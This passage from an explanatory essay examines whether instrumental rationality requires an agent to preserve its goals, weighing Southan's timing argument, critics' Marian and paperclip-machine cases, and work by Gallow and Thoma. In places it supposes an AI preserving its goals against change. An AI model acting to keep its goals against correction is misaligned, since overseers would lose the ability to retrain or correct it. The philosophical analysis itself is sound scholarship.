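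Southan defends the argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. It includes the case of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. She has failed to do what her old goal required, but she no longer has that goal. Southan claims that an agent who drops a goal is not thereby means-irrational. He does not claim that agents will drop their goals, and he agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

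A critic in the discussion replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and keeping her goal is a necessary means to that.

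Southan and his co-authors anticipate this reply, which they call the "delay objection". They accept that it is normally irrational to make sure now that one will lack the necessary means later, and throwing away the paint would presumably count. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because Marian does not have the goal when she fails to achieve it. The critic answers that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, and that Marian fails to take them on the first day.

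The exception is hard to defend. Suppose Marian will lose interest at midnight whatever she does, but she can hire a painter today to finish the wall tomorrow. If she wants the wall to be blue, she has a good reason to hire him, even though she won't care about the wall by the time he finishes. People who write wills also act for results they won't be alive to want. If Marian should hire the painter to get a blue wall, it is unclear why she need not press a button that would serve the same purpose.

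The argument works better for ends that depend on the agent still having them. On Monday, Ronya may want to eat cake on Tuesday only if she still feels like it then. If she drops the goal because she no longer feels like cake, she loses nothing, even by the standards she had on Monday.

### Which utility function judges the future?

Other critics object that the argument applies only to agents who do not judge the future by their present goals. Suppose a machine that values paperclips will make 10 of them today whatever it does. If it keeps its goal, it will make 10 more tomorrow. If it switches to valuing cakes, it will make 30 cakes tomorrow and no paperclips. Each paperclip or cake is worth 1 to an agent that values it.

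| How the machine judges its options | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both days by today's utility function | 20 | 10 |
| Each day by the utility function it has that day | 20 | 40 |
| Today only | 10 | 10 |

The machine starts with the same utility function in every row. It keeps its goal in the first row, gives it up in the second, and has no reason to do either in the third. One critic observes that an agent that followed the second rule would want to adopt very easy goals. Southan answers that his argument does not depend on any particular utility function and is not a prediction of what agents will do.

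Another objection is that someone who does not care whether his goal comes about hardly has a goal. An employee who tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to do so, is not being honest. Southan uses a broader notion of a goal, as an end that an agent intends to bring about. He disputes the claim that means-rationality alone would lead any rational agent to preserve its goals. He grants that an AI might preserve them for other reasons, for example if it cared about them as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder.

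Gallow found earlier, in *Instrumental Divergence*, that instrumental rationality biases agents towards preserving their desires, even if we select those desires at random. This supports part of the convergence thesis, but it does not refute Southan and his co-authors, since rationality can favour something more often than not without requiring it.

The table suggests that an end's persistence comes from the choice rule, not the utility function. A function that assigns 1 to each paperclip does not specify which function will guide tomorrow's choices. Models of agents usually fill this gap by using the same function at every step. When the wind blew the walker back to cell 1, she set off again partly because the model used the same ranking as before.

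If the machine judges both today and tomorrow by today's utility function, it already has a reason to keep its present goal, even if the function places no separate value on keeping it. If it judges each day by the function it has that day, adding such a value to make the goal persist may not help, because the value would be gone tomorrow along with the rest of the old function.

The money pump argument also depends on preferences persisting. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, points out that an agent with circular preferences might avoid losing money by briefly adjusting them when it matters and otherwise keeping them. Thoma argues that instrumental rationality rules this out only for agents who want to be disposed to choose in a stable way over time and across situations. An agent without this desire has more freedom than standard decision theory allows.

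Even an agent that judges everything by its present utilities may sometimes do better by changing them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, which may make others more willing to deal with it.

More often, judging the future by one's present utilities protects the ends one has and makes new ones harder to acquire. In September, the chess club is worth 6 to the student and the music class is worth 2, so by those utilities she should join the club. If she takes the class anyway, either those utilities left out a wish to become a music lover, or she is letting a self who does not yet exist influence her choice.
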